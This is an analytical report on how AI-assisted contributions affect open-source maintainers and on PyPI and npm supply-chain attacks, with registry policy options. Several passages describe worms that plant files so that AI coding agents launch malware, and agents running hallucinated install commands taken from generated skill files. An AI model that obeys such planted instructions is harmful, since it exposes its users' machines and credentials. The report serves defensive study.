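At EuroPython 2026, pyOpenSci, an organisation that supports scientific Python packages, held a discussion with fifteen maintainers that lasted more than two hours. In *When the Human Disappears*, Leah Wasser of pyOpenSci (2026) reports that the conversation kept returning to the loss of contact with people, although she had expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code.

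Several maintainers said they enjoyed helping a contributor turn a bug report into a working fix. That contributor was usually a user of the project, so the exchange also taught the maintainer what users needed. When a contributor relies on an agent, the agent answers comments that the maintainer wrote for a person, and the contributor may never realise that there is someone to talk to.

Suspicion of AI use also hurts people who did nothing wrong. One maintainer told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, then learned that the contributor had written it by hand the night before. Another redid a bot's small fixes to avoid giving an agent credit, which took more work than merging them.

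The testimony of fifteen volunteers from scientific Python and Linux projects can't show how common any of this is, but it points to an effect that the counts miss. If contact with contributors is part of a maintainer's reward, slop reduces that reward as well as adding work. In Koren and colleagues' model, this would lower π and raise τ, on top of any lost income.

### Copilot and experienced developers

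A survey can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed in a project. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, tried to isolate that effect using Copilot's first limited preview, which began in June 2021. They compared Microsoft-owned repositories in the five languages Copilot officially supported, such as Python and JavaScript, with others in languages it didn't, such as Java and C#. The data cover a year on either side of the preview.

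Across 2,755 repositories, contributors in the supported languages added about 18% more lines of code and opened about 4% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. Rework, measured as the number of commits added to a pull request after submission, rose by 2.4%.

Xu and colleagues interpret the extra rework as a sign of lower quality. It may also mean that pull requests got bigger, since lines of code rose much faster than the number of pull requests, and a bigger change usually needs more correction. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) offers some evidence against a general decline in quality. It examined 151 repositories that openly mentioned using AI and found no general rise in code churn, the amount of code that developers add, change and delete over time. Churn and rework are different measures, so both results could hold.

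The researchers grouped 1,699 individual contributors by how many commits they had made before the preview. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | – |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | – | – |
| Third quarter | – | – | – |
| Most active quarter | −19.3% | – | +6.5% (borderline) |

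Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute, and that experienced developers then had to review more code and could write less.

The size of these changes doesn't fit that explanation very well. The researchers estimate that each of the most active contributors reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to take an extraordinarily long time to displace that much coding.

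Regression to the mean could explain much of the drop. People who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and people who did very little tend to do more, with or without Copilot. That produces the same stepwise pattern as the second column. A comparison group can correct for this, but only if the analysis compares the busiest contributors in the supported languages with the busiest in the others. The published equations have no separate term for how the busiest people in the comparison group changed.

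This objection applies less to the increase in reviewing, because regression to the mean should have reduced the number of reviews by busy people too. However, the 6.5% increase is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086), and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. The same contributors also reviewed work in about 5% more repositories, a statistically stronger result.

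### Where the Copilot studies disagree

By contrast, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues found that developers spent more of their time writing code after GitHub introduced Copilot, according to a summary by one of the researchers on the PyTorch website. Yeverechyahu and colleagues also found more commits in Python packages.

This conflicts with the 19% fall in commits, which is the figure I trust least because of the problem with the comparison group. The extra reviewing is easier to reconcile with the gains, since an assistant can make it easier for maintainers to write code even as other people's assistants give them more to read. Whether a maintainer benefits overall depends on how many outsiders contribute to the project.

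Song, Agarwal and Wen, whose study of Copilot is cited by Raskin and colleagues, found that AI made it easier for new people to take part but slowed coordination. A project can therefore produce more code while each change takes longer to agree on.

None of these percentages is likely to apply to agents. Copilot in 2021 only completed lines, whereas an agent can do everything from finding an issue to submitting the pull request, which Raskin and colleagues call a "one-click" contribution. Agents will probably add far more to maintainers' queues than autocomplete did, but they will probably also save maintainers more of their own time, as Balter's experience with his WordPress plugin suggests.

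The contributors in the Copilot data also differed from the people maintainers now complain about, who are mostly strangers. Xu and colleagues kept only contributors who had been active in more than three of the Microsoft repositories, so even the least active quarter were fairly familiar with the projects. The Copilot studies found more contributions and somewhat more reviewing, which supports the direction of the effect, but they provide little evidence of its present size.

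### Removing the reward: curl's bug bounty

Security reports, like pull requests, can take less work to write than to check, and a false one can take more of a maintainer's time because it has to be taken seriously. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported real flaws. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project was overwhelmed by AI slop in these reports. In January 2026 the news site BleepingComputer reported that curl was ending the payments.

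By April, Stenberg's account had changed. Zorz quotes him as saying that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more "really good security reports", almost all made with the help of AI.

The timing suggests that ending payments for reports helped, as contributors' incentives would lead us to expect. A false report takes almost no effort to generate, so even a small chance of payment makes it worth sending. But models also got much better at finding real flaws over the same months, and one project's experience isn't enough to separate the two causes.

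One reason not to ban all AI-assisted reports is that curl would have lost the good ones. Good reports also create work, because somebody has to fix each flaw. A maintainer would presumably choose to do that work, but not to explain to a stranger why a reported flaw doesn't exist.

### Limiting who can send changes

GitHub has given maintainers new ways to reduce the number of pull requests they receive. In February 2026 it added settings that let a project turn them off, and in June it let projects limit how many a person without write access (permission to change the code directly) can have open at once.

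A per-person limit on pull requests works best against someone who sends dozens. Wasser recently banned an apparent agent that had submitted dozens to a project within hours, for issues nobody had yet assessed. But the 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had sent one. Limiting each account to one pull request in total across all projects would have prevented only 712 of them, or 40%. GitHub's actual limit is looser, because closing one pull request makes room for the next.

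Other projects filter by reputation. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires someone to vouch for new contributors. The transformers project has a bot that flags pull requests from new GitHub accounts, or from accounts that have copied an unusually large number of repositories in a day. The project has also closed a pull request because it did not allow generative AI in a first contribution. Bleasel reports that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting any outside pull requests.

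### The cost to newcomers

Maintainers who filter contributions by sender save time because they don't have to read each change, but for the same reason they treat careful and careless beginners alike.

Suppose a large project receives 100 pull requests, of which 40 come from newcomers and 31 are slop. If all the slop comes from newcomers, blocking them removes 31 bad pull requests and nine good ones, which seems reasonable for a tired maintainer. If a third of the slop comes from people the project already knows, blocking newcomers is much harder to justify, because it removes about 21 bad pull requests and 19 good ones.

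A project that blocks newcomers because of AI-written submissions may save time this year but have nobody to take over in five years, which is a greater loss than the changes it turns away. Most maintainers started as outsiders who fixed something small, received some criticism and gradually took on more. According to pyOpenSci's account of a maintainers' meeting at PyCon US 2026, AI is already disrupting this route, because a newcomer can submit a plausible change without learning how the project works. One participant said that AI had "made growing long-term contributors very hard".

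Early signs suggest that newcomers are finding it harder to get changes accepted. Afroz, Miller and colleagues, whose work Raskin and colleagues summarise, compared 2025 activity in 294 repositories with a forecast based on earlier trends. Pull requests increased and the share that maintainers merged fell, more so for one-time contributors than for others. One-time contributors' work may have got worse, maintainers may have become less patient with strangers, or both.

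In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But more maintainers said newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less, and only 13% thought AI had improved trust in their community. Newcomers probably also find it harder now to get a response to their first pull request from someone who has the time.

Reputation can also be faked. Wasser has heard of people who set up agent accounts that earn trust with valid contributions before doing harm. Requiring someone to vouch for a newcomer makes this harder but favours people who already know somebody in the project.

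Some projects ask for evidence about the change instead. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes pull requests that lack proof of testing and invites the sender to add a screenshot or video. Others accept a fix only from the person assigned to the issue. An agent can satisfy some of these rules, and they may put off a nervous beginner, but nobody needs an existing reputation to meet them.

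Similarly, a low limit on open pull requests barely affects honest beginners, since few people have three good fixes ready for a project they have just discovered. Turning off pull requests stops beginners from submitting any, so it makes more sense as a temporary measure during a flood of submissions than as a permanent rule.

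## Incident reports: malware and spam in PyPI and npm

An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish a release directly to the registry, without getting a pull request approved. Many of the most serious attacks on npm and PyPI since September 2025 worked this way. AI had no known part in most of them, and the incident reports contain no confirmed case of anyone installing a malicious package because a model had invented its name.

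### What AI contributed

The table sorts the main incidents into four classes: a model invented the package's name, assistants or agents multiplied installs of a bad package, the malware targeted or misused AI tools, or AI played no known part. The last column shows how certain each classification is.

| Incident | What AI contributed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, harmless test (PyPI, 2024) | A model invented the name | High |
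| react-codeshift, harmless registration (npm, January 2026) | A model invented the name | High |
| unused-imports, malware (npm) | A model invented the name | Low |
| LiteLLM, hijacked package (PyPI, March 2026) | An AI tool was the target | Medium |
| Miasma worm (npm and GitHub, June 2026) | The malware misused AI tools | High |
| keyv worm (npm, August 2026) | The malware misused AI tools | High |
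| Shai-Hulud worm (npm, September 2025) | No known part | High |
| Shai-Hulud variant (npm and PyPI, May 2026) | No known part | Medium |
| IndonesianFoods, spam flood (npm, from 2024) | No known part | Medium |
| Flooding Dropper, malware flood (npm, August 2026) | No known part | Medium |

None of these incidents belongs in the second class. Agents install so many packages that some agents almost certainly downloaded hijacked releases. But download logs record which installer was used, such as pip, without showing whether a person or an agent ran it.

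When we say AI played "no known part" in an incident, we mean only in how the package got its name and reached its victims. The attackers may still have used AI to write the code. Amazon says generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*.

### Names that models invented

The best-documented invented package name is react-codeshift. No package had that name until a security researcher registered it on 14 January 2026. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to run it by then.

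In all 237 repositories, the mistake traces back to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 generated "skills", files of written instructions that agents load for particular tasks. At least two of the skills included a command to run react-codeshift. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. About 100 forks kept the file in its original place, one user copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese.

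Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five. An unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and security scanners on its first day and none after that, so Eriksen attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the instructions. This is plausible, but a curious person running the command would leave the same record, so it is much less certain who downloaded the package than where its name came from.

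An earlier test reached far more people. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting a non-existent Python package called huggingface-cli, and uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the README of a public repository, so some of the downloads probably came from people following that README.

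Durnas also describes unused-imports, a malicious npm package that still had 233 downloads a week in early February. A model could easily produce this name instead of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real package for finding unneeded code. So could a programmer who half remembers the longer name. Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attacker intended.

Other claims are harder to assess. Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists 128 "phantom" npm packages as slopsquatting, with 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026, or about 950 each. Some of those names may have come from people, who can also write documentation that names an unpublished package. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, cites Events Channel, with 168,000 downloads, as an example of attackers exploiting an invented name, but the download count doesn't show that a model ever suggested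 that name.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that collected passwords and access keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token stolen after attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project used Trivy in its automated build process.

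The most widely quoted figure is 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. But PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads and says that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed before it quarantined the versions. LiteLLM estimates that time at about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts it at about three hours.

PyPI imposed the quarantine, so it should know best when the attack ended. The two download counts are also compatible, since they average about 1,020 downloads a minute over the shorter period and 780 over the longer one. FutureSearch's figure probably covers only the first part of the attack.

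FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most of these set a minimum version but no maximum. Many programs that use these packages have a lockfile, so the share of installations at risk may have been lower than 88%. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. This is consistent with its download figures, since 780 downloads a minute is 46% of the usual 1,700 or so.

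The number of victims is still unknown because the downloads include automated builds and the two versions behaved differently. One version, which accounted for 32,464 of the 46,996 downloads FutureSearch counted, ran its malicious code whenever Python started, including during installation. The other ran it only if the program loaded a particular component.

The attackers hijacked an AI tool, but they may not have chosen it because it was an AI tool. They also published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service, which suggests they used whatever credentials they could get. AI played no known part in the telnyx attack.

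HeroDevs' *The LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that engineers discovered the attack while testing a plugin for the coding assistant Cursor. The plugin installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, and the engineers noticed because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine became unresponsive. This is the closest example in the reports of an assistant increasing the number of installs, but it is a single installation, and the plugin would have pulled in the same version if a person had installed it by hand.

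### Worms that spread through trusted accounts

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, the first large worm (self-spreading malware) on npm. The attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to add malicious install scripts to popular packages. When someone installed one of these packages, the script looked for credentials, including npm tokens it could use to publish infected versions of other packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

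Reputation signals did not protect programmers from the worm. A programmer could have carefully chosen a package whose stars, downloads and maintainer history were all genuine, used it safely for years, and then received the worm in a routine update.

Variants followed in 2026. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes one in May that infected 170 npm packages and spread to PyPI. The infected packages included some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, but also some from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and the search software OpenSearch, so AI companies don't seem to have been the main target.

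On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. OpenSourceMalware calls this campaign Miasma. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found that another branch of the same worm planted files in GitHub repositories instead of using npm. These files could start the malware when a developer opened a copy of the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor.

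The August worm combined both methods. Microsoft found it in more than 400 npm packages, including keyv and flat-cache, and believes the attackers began with stolen maintainer credentials. The worm could also add configuration files for Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code to its victims' repositories, so later use of either tool would restart the malware. Microsoft found this feature in the worm's code, which makes the classification fairly certain, although the worm could have spread through npm without the feature.

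Another npm worm included settings for using a local AI model to rewrite the worm's code, presumably to make it harder to recognise. According to *sandworm mode npm worm ai toolchain poisoning*, the feature was switched off and the worm lacked the code to run it.

Other hijacks had no known connection to AI. *September 2025 NPM Attack Hit 2.6B Weekly Downloads* describes how a phishing email to one maintainer led to malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. It also reports that a North Korean group compromised Axios, a package with 100 million weekly downloads, on 31 March 2026.

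Some attackers no longer need to steal a password or a long-lived token to publish malware. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that in August 2026, a flaw in one project's automated release process let an outsider publish ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 downloads a month. The project used trusted publishing, in which a verified build service releases the package with short-lived credentials. A valid record of where a package was built can confirm which service published it, but not that the code is safe. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports a hijacked package that carried such a record.

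### Packages that were malicious from the start

Attackers also publish packages of their own, sometimes for years before anyone notices. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight npm packages published in one campaign since August 2023. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) covers a package with millions of recorded downloads. Its harmful code ran when a program used the package, not during installation. In May 2026, Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) identified packages that imitated companies' internal ones. AI had no known role in any of these cases.

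The largest floods consist mostly of junk packages. The IndonesianFoods campaign began filling npm with fake web projects in early 2024, probably to make money, and many of them stayed there for almost two years. OffSeq's *Over 67,000 Fake npm Packages Flood Registry in Worm-Like Spam Attack* gives totals of 46,000 and 67,000, while Nesbitt lists more than 150,000. A simple script can produce packages like these, so their number is not evidence that AI was used.

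A smaller flood in August 2026 was more dangerous because every package delivered malware that could take control of the user's computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788 packages, most of them published within 48 hours. Despite the title, the article gives no example of a model suggesting any of the names, and it says the names may have been random.

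Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* reports that the attackers combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words to make names like dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, and spread the packages across many throwaway accounts. A model is unlikely to suggest that name in response to a programmer's question.

Dependency confusion seems more likely to me than slopsquatting. Many of the packages had version numbers of 35 or above, and an installer that finds both a public and an internal package may choose the one with the higher version number. The malware also contained references to Russian financial companies, whose internal packages could have had similar names. Researchers could test the slopsquatting explanation by prompting models with relevant questions and checking whether any of the 788 names appear.

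### What the totals count

Security companies' totals differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* gives Sonatype's figure for 2025, and daily.dev's *JFrog report recaps a tumultuous year in supply chain security* gives JFrog's. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* covers research by the software company Databricks. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* counts incidents instead of packages, and Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts campaigns.

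| Counted by | Period | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2025 | New malicious packages in several registries | 454,648 |
| JFrog | 2025 | Malicious npm "package instances" | 171,592 |
| Databricks | December 2025 to October 2026 | Malicious npm packages that a second source confirmed | About 5,400 |
| Rubrik | January to July 2026 | Incidents | More than 400 |
| Phoenix Security | June 2024 to June 2026 | Campaigns | 59 |

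Even counts of the same attack differ. For the August worm, Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* lists 384 packages and 1,136 malicious versions, with both numbers still rising. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* probably counts versions as packages. For the August flood, Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 865 package files but only 789 different packages.

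A single campaign can dominate a year's malware count. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* counted 394,877 new malware packages in that quarter, largely from one automated campaign. It describes this as 476% more than in the previous three quarters combined, which implies about 68,600 packages in those quarters. Sonatype puts the fourth quarter's share of the year at nearly 89%, but its growth figure implies 85% and its annual total implies 87%.

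Sonatype's running total of open source malware also roughly doubled in nine months, from 877,522 in *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025) to 1.8 million in the *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*. npm accounted for 96.6% of the Q2 2026 count, and Sonatype names large-scale "repository abuse" as one of the main causes. The doubling doesn't mean that programmers became twice as likely to install malware.

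Some packages reported as malicious are researchers' tests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes reports of malicious packages through OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. OpenSourceMalware attributes between 25 and 41% of the packages added to OSV as malicious from October 2024 to January 2025 to researchers seeking bug bounties, who may upload a harmless package to show that a company would install it. The number of OSV reports is therefore a poor measure of crime, although a report is still useful for checking a particular package.

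Totals can also be too low. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) found that public advisories had missed some of the eight packages Arghire describes, even though the campaign had been running for three years.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against malicious packages, and large totals help them sell it. These companies also discover many real attacks, so their findings are useful, but what they count needs checking. GitHub owns npm, so it would prefer the registry to look safe.

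GitHub reports that hundreds of the packages published on npm each day contain malicious code. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, that is between 0.7 and 3% of the daily total. GitHub's scanners check every version, and a person reviews each detection before the company acts, which should keep false alarms low. The percentage measures packages published rather than installed, and most new packages have very few users.

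None of these totals measures the share of installations that deliver malware, which is what a programmer would want to know. Sonatype reports its 454,648 packages alongside 9.8 trillion downloads, but nobody knows how many of those downloads were malicious. LiteLLM is a rare case with enough data for a rough calculation. Its 119,000 malicious downloads equaled 0.6 to 0.8% of its usual 15 to 20 million weekly downloads. For most packages in most weeks, the share is presumably zero.

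It is also unclear whether attacks are becoming more common. Phoenix Security recorded 14 campaigns in 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026. But Databricks found a steady rate of malicious packages among all published packages once it counted each campaign as a single actor. Its data begin in December 2025, so it could have missed an earlier rise. Even a steady rate would mean more attacks in total, because the number of new packages is growing.

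### Invented names and stolen credentials

There is no confirmed case in which an attacker chose a package name because models suggest it and a victim installed the package for that reason. The closest is the one malicious package that Churilov found under a name that models had already invented. Nobody has shown why its publisher chose the name or whether anyone installed it. The evidence for unused-imports is weaker, because nobody has published a test showing that models suggested the name before the attacker registered it.

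By contrast, at least six of the attacks described above used stolen credentials or hijacked accounts: the phishing attack on chalk and debug, Shai-Hulud, its three variants, and the campaign against LiteLLM and telnyx. They affected hundreds of packages. In the Databricks study, compromised legitimate packages made up 7% of the total, or about 380.

Databricks also attributes more than 99% of "download exposure" to these compromised packages. That figure describes how many users an attacker could reach, not how many installed malware, because it uses monthly download counts, which seem to include safe versions. If a malicious version is available for 2.5 hours, only about 0.35% of the month's downloads fall within that time. Counting only those downloads would reduce a 99 to 1 ratio of compromised packages to attackers' own packages to roughly 0.35 to 1, so the attackers' own packages would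 account for more malicious downloads. If the ratio were 999 to 1, the compromised packages would still account for more.

Attacks that use stolen credentials are also much easier to detect. The maintainer can see a release they didn't make, and a popular package has many users who may notice a problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM within hours. A programmer who installs an unfamiliar package on a model's advice may never find out that the name was invented, and the registry records only the download. Investigators would need the assistant's conversation or an agent's log to see whether the name came from the model, the user or a web page.

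## Policy options for PyPI and npm

PyPI and npm have tightened their rules considerably since September 2025, mainly to make stolen credentials less useful. Of the further options, delaying installation of new releases by a few days would have prevented the most harm. Some measures against package names invented by AI assistants are easy enough to be worth adopting, even though such names have caused hardly any known damage. Fees and identity checks are harder to justify because they would probably keep out more honest beginners than criminals.

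### What the registries do now

PyPI normalises package names, so My_Package and my-package count as the same name, and it keeps a list of prohibited names. Churilov reported 109 or 121 invented PyPI names, depending on the count, and these rules already block roughly two thirds of them, leaving 41 available.

PyPI can quarantine a project suspected of being malicious, which prevents installation while an administrator investigates. PyPI also publishes each project's status in a form that installers can read. npm replaces removed malware with a placeholder, which prevents anyone else from taking the name.

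PyPI has required two-factor login, meaning a password plus a second proof of identity, since January 2024. If the second proof is a typed code, a fake login page can pass it on to the real site. WebAuthn, the standard behind hardware security keys, ties the proof to the site's address, so a phishing page at pypj.org can't obtain one that works on pypi.org, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. On npm, GitHub says a high-impact account becomes read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code.

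Some npm tokens let automated systems publish packages without two-factor authentication. After a worm in May 2026, npm revoked the existing tokens of this kind that had write access. Since July, such tokens can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers (GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) lists all the restrictions). They can still publish directly, and GitHub doesn't expect to end that until about January 2027.

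The replacement is staged publishing, in which a token can upload a release but a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor login. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that the new tokens can still change the labels that determine which version gets installed. Someone who steals a token might use it to send users back to an old version with a known flaw.

Both registries support trusted publishing and let maintainers publish signed provenance, a record of where a package was built and from which source code. Smith (2026) reports in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* that npm now cancels a trusted publishing configuration that hasn't produced a release within 48 hours.

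PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a rule that stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. Some projects used to add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. But only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, so the rule inconveniences few people.

Besides blocking install scripts, npm 12 by default refuses dependencies that come from a git repository or a web address instead of the registry. GitHub notes that users also have to approve packages that compile a component during installation, even if those packages have no explicit install script. PyPI can't impose an equivalent rule on its own, because the installer decides whether to build a source distribution.

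Neither PyPI nor npm has announced a rule specifically for AI-generated packages. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since publishers can remove any sign that they used AI.

### Reserving invented names

A registry could refuse to register names that models often invent, or hold each registration until somebody has checked it. Making a list of such names is cheap. Churilov estimates that a comparable test of five models would cost about $1,160.

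Banning every package published under a name that an AI assistant invented would block too many harmless ones. Of the 25 packages that people published under the invented names in Churilov's test, only one is known to have contained malware. Holding such packages for review would be fairer, and a very small team could handle the work, since 25 packages in six months is about one a week.

PyPI could also find risky names in its own data, without querying any models, by looking for import names and commands that differ from the package name. For example, the package huggingface_hub includes a command called huggingface-cli. PyPI could reserve such names for the maintainers of widely used packages.

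Raj and Sahu's results suggest that this would cover a large part of the problem. Their detector flagged 179 package names in models' answers, 90 of which already existed on PyPI. At least 54 of the 90 were names such as pil and faiss, which are correct in an import line but can lead to the wrong package in an install command. Because those names are already taken, it is too late to reserve them. Their rightful users would have to request a transfer, and PyPI has described an ever-growing backlog of name disputes.

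This option would prevent very few known attacks, which is the best argument against spending much on it. A published list could also help attackers. Churilov found no detectable effect when a list became public, but the registries have no reason to take that risk.

### Logs of missing packages

When an installer requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns an error and can record the name. If thousands of machines request the same missing package, the name is dangerous whether it came from a model, a typo in a tutorial or a programmer's bad memory. The registry could put any attempt to register that name on hold.

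This would probably have caught huggingface-cli, which attracted thousands of downloads a month, but it might have missed react-codeshift, because roughly two requests a day would be hard to notice among millions of failed requests.

Nesbitt has heard people call these logs "toxic waste" because they would give attackers a list of names worth registering. They also contain the names of companies' internal packages, which installers sometimes request from the public registry by mistake. Attackers need those names for dependency confusion.

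A registry can reduce the danger by keeping a count for each requested name, deleting the raw logs and never publishing the totals. It should count separate networks rather than requests, so that one person with a script can't push a name onto the list. Companies would benefit too, because the registry would hold an outsider's attempt to register one of their internal names.

### Cooldowns and upload queues

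William Woodruff argues for cooldowns, in which users wait a few days before installing a new release. People usually spot a hijacked release within hours, so users who wait avoid the malware (summarised in Willison, 2025). GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. A cooldown would have protected LiteLLM users, since PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about two and a half hours.

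Most installers now offer a cooldown, but their settings differ. npm measures the cooldown in days, while the alternative installer pnpm measures it in minutes and waits one day by default (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*). Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation wants every tool to accept the same kind of global setting, such as seven days.

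Few projects turn on a cooldown themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. In the ten months after Dependabot gained a cooldown setting, 135 of the repositories (9%) adopted it, and seven days was the most common choice. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for routine updates, which will probably protect far more projects than the optional setting did.

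The main drawback of cooldowns is that bug fixes arrive later. Dependabot exempts security updates from them, and npm now warns users when a cooldown blocks a security fix.

Delaying the installation of new packages doesn't help against malware that nobody has noticed. An attacker can register a package name invented by an AI model and leave the package there for a week before any model suggests it to a user. PyPI (2025) handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours, but that period seems to start when somebody reports the package, not when the attacker publishes it.

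PyPI's 14-day rule leaves a smaller gap. If an installer uses a seven-day cooldown, an attacker could add a malicious file to a release on its tenth day. To prevent this, the installer has to check the age of each file as well as that of the release.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first. The LiteLLM attack supports this point, since engineers discovered it when their own machine stopped responding. If everybody had waited three days, they might have found it three days later. But security companies scan many new releases without using them, so detection doesn't depend entirely on victims.

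Paterson proposes an upload queue instead, in which the registry accepts a release but doesn't distribute it until a waiting period has passed. The Linux distribution Debian holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue protects everyone equally, including people who have never heard of cooldowns. But it also delays urgent fixes, so the registry would have to decide which releases can skip the wait, and attackers would describe their malicious releases as urgent fixes.

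npm already has a very short queue. Since July 2026 it has scanned new releases before making them available, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). It then publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes npm's scanning but expects it to catch mainly crude attacks. A code scan can't recognise dependency confusion, where the harm comes from the package's name, or a clean package that turns malicious three weeks later. OpenSourceMalware also doubts that people can review detections within five minutes. They may not need to review them that quickly, since the five minutes could apply only to packages that pass the scan.

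False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 daily releases are malicious and the scanner catches them all, but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 300 safe releases, so about half of its detections would be wrong. Holding releases in the queue longer would give reviewers time to separate the malicious ones from the safe ones.

### Limits and fees for mass publishing

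SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that one account published more than 150,000 bad packages within days. With a limit of 20 new packages a day, the account would have needed about 20 years to publish that many.

Attackers can avoid a limit on the number of projects per account by opening more accounts. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign in which about 250 accounts published 1,525 empty projects, or roughly six each. No reasonable limit per account would have stopped this, but a limit on new accounts might have, because the attackers opened 207 accounts in four hours, all with addresses from one email provider.

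PyPI learned of the campaign 12 days after the first project appeared, when a user reported that a language model had recommended a project that didn't exist. By then the accounts had published 1,497 of the projects. An automatic alert for a sudden rise in accounts or empty projects could have exposed the campaign much earlier without restricting other users.

A $1 fee for each new package would discourage spam, but hardly any of the attacks that steal passwords. The spammer behind 150,000 packages would have paid $150,000, but the attackers who published 788 malicious packages in August 2026 would have paid less than $800, and someone registering a single invented name would have paid $1. Even this small fee could exclude a student without a payment card or a programmer in a country that card companies don't serve.

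Broad restrictions on registration also hurt honest users. PyPI temporarily refused all outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses, and lifted the ban only after adding a better email check. TechRadar's *PyPl suspends new projects and user sign-ups following flood of malware* describes an even broader restriction, a suspension that shut out every newcomer while it lasted. Registration limits should therefore start high and apply mainly to sudden bursts, with exceptions for organisations that publish many packages from one project.

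### Stronger proof of who publishes

The Shai-Hulud worm and its variants spread through stolen credentials. Staged publishing would have made this much harder, because the worms could have uploaded infected releases but not approved them. Staged publishing would also help when an attacker takes over an automated build, as happened in August 2026 to a project that already used trusted publishing.

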